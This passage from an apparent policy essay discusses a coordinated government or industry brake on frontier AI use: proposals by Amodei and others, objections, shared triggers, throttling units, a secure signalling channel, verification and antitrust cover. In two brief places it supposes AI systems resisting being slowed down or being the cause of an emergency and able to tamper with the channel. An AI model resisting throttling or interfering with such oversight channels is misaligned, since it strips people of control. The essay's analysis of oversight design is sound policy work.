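The two essays of 30 November concern slower measures than emergency throttling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down enough to develop it safely. One of his five principles for legislation would make companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. Another principle would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that passed set capability thresholds without matching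 safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Altman and Brockman similarly want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new step. Rules like these would bind every leading developer at once, unlike the House bill's emergency orders. But they would govern how fast models improve over months, and would give a regulator no way to halve the use of existing models within a day.

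Anthropic had asked for something closer to that in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the company wanted a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, and that Amodei cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as an example to follow.

### Objections to giving anyone this power

Some critics think the companies want regulation for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company bends the rules in its own favour, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged this accusation and replied that Anthropic has tried to put caution ahead of speed. The Blaze's *America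 doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers.

The charge has some force against licensing, audits and limits on training, which could keep newcomers out for years, but less against a brief reduction in use. If every provider cut its customers' use by the same percentage for a day, market shares would stay roughly the same. Under the House bill's thresholds, small firms would not have to cut use and might gain customers. Unfairness is more likely to come from a list of approved customers, if the large providers drew it up together and favoured their own clients.

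Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that such a power would work. He told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately to solve a cyber intrusion, and "far more likely" to use it in the wrong ways. The June suspension gives his view some support, because the government acted quickly but without an agreed account of the danger, and it cut off defenders along with everyone else. A law that allowed partial cuts and required published reasons would reduce the risk of misuse, but a president could still slow a company for political reasons. The draft requires a report to Congress after each order but sets no deadline.

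Other critics want more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do this. Casar's objection also applies to emergency throttling of such a system, because it could resist being slowed down, unlike a weaker one.

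### What a joint brake would need

#### A shared trigger

Several companies could not act together if each waited for its own proof. Suppose that five providers each have a detector that goes off by mistake on 1 per cent of days. If any single alarm slowed all five, customers would face a false slowdown on about 18 days a year. If at least two alarms had to sound on the same day, false slowdowns would occur about once in three years:

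chance per day = 1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.001

If each detector caught 95 per cent of real incidents, a danger that affected all five companies would still trigger the slowdown almost every time. However, this calculation assumes that the detectors' mistakes are independent, and one false rumour could set off several alarms. The rule would also miss a danger that only one company could see, such as a fault in its own unreleased model. That company would need the right to ask the others for a growth freeze or another mild restriction while they looked at its evidence.

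#### Common units for the cut

An instruction to "cut limits by 90 per cent" would have different effects at different companies. The same English text comes to a different number of tokens at each one, OpenAI counts cached input toward its limits while Anthropic usually does not, and customers using far less than their limits would hardly notice. It would be better to agree on a result, such as the fall in output tokens across all of a provider's customers compared with the same hour a week earlier, and let each company reach it with the controls it has. A provider that served mostly agents would also need a target for input tokens, since agents read far more than they write.

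Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the basis for shared capability thresholds. A joint slowdown could use such thresholds to decide which models to throttle, and a separate unit to set how much to throttle them.

A regulator can order a graded cut across an industry without closing it, as the FAA did with US air travel in November 2025. It ordered airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 busy airports, starting at 4 per cent, because too few air traffic controllers were at work during a government shutdown. Competing airlines all made the same percentage cut, and each chose which flights to drop. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because flights are easier to count than tokens and passengers can't switch airlines as quickly as users can switch AI providers.

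#### A secure channel

Anyone who could forge the signal could slow every major AI service in the country, or send a false all-clear in the middle of an attack. A message would need a digital signature, and a person at each company should confirm it by a separate route, such as a phone call to a number agreed in advance. The channel should also not run on any system that the companies' own AI agents can reach, since those agents might be the reason for the slowdown.

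The message could be short, giving the models covered, the target, the start time, and when the cut would lapse or come up for review. It would have to reach cloud hosts as well as developers. Amodei's second essay supports an incident hotline between the US and China. That would help if the danger crossed between American and Chinese providers, though the two governments would then have to pass the message on to their companies.

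#### Proof that everyone has cut

Each provider in a joint slowdown would gain customers by cheating, and would suspect the others of doing so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this point about Anthropic's announcement that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Outsiders had not seen the original date, so they could not check the delay. Anthropic's share prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the blog concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk.

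An independent body could check customer limits by holding ordinary accounts with every provider and sending test requests each minute, much as Simon Willison's script did on the night Fable 5 disappeared. It would see a cut in pay-as-you-go limits almost at once, but it could not see reserved capacity, the approved list or a company's own agents. To check those, it would need people inside the companies, such as the embedded evaluators with employee-like access whom Anthropic has begun to admit, or the auditors under the White House accord. They could compare total output before and after the signal to slow down, and publish only the percentage change without revealing any customer's business.

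#### Legal cover for rivals

In most industries, competitors who agree to reduce output are running a cartel, and a safety motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competition on price would endanger the public. AI companies that privately agreed to throttle their customers at the same time would face a real legal risk in the US, and probably in the EU too.

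A government order to each company would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. A public alert from an agency might also avoid it, if each company had decided independently beforehand how to respond. The US Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. These agreements require consultations and a formal finding from the attorney general, so officials would have to set them up well before an emergency.

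A company that slowed a hospital's service because of a fault in a competitor's model could also face a breach-of-contract claim from the hospital. The House draft requires companies to obey a slowdown order but does not expressly protect them from customers' lawsuits. The duty to obey might not cover a company that joined a slowdown voluntarily.

#### A first drill

Providers have started to build some of these pieces. The scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google might become part of a shared trigger, and the auditors under the accord could verify a cut. Neither effort includes a joint cut in customers' limits.

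In a small first test, two providers and an independent auditor could recruit fifty customers who use both services, pay them in credits, and lower their limits at both companies during the same hour. In a second hour, only one provider would lower its limits. Comparing the two hours would show how much work moves to the other provider when only one slows down, which anyone planning a slowdown needs to know. If most of the displaced work went to a third company in the first hour, the organizers could invite that company to join the next test.
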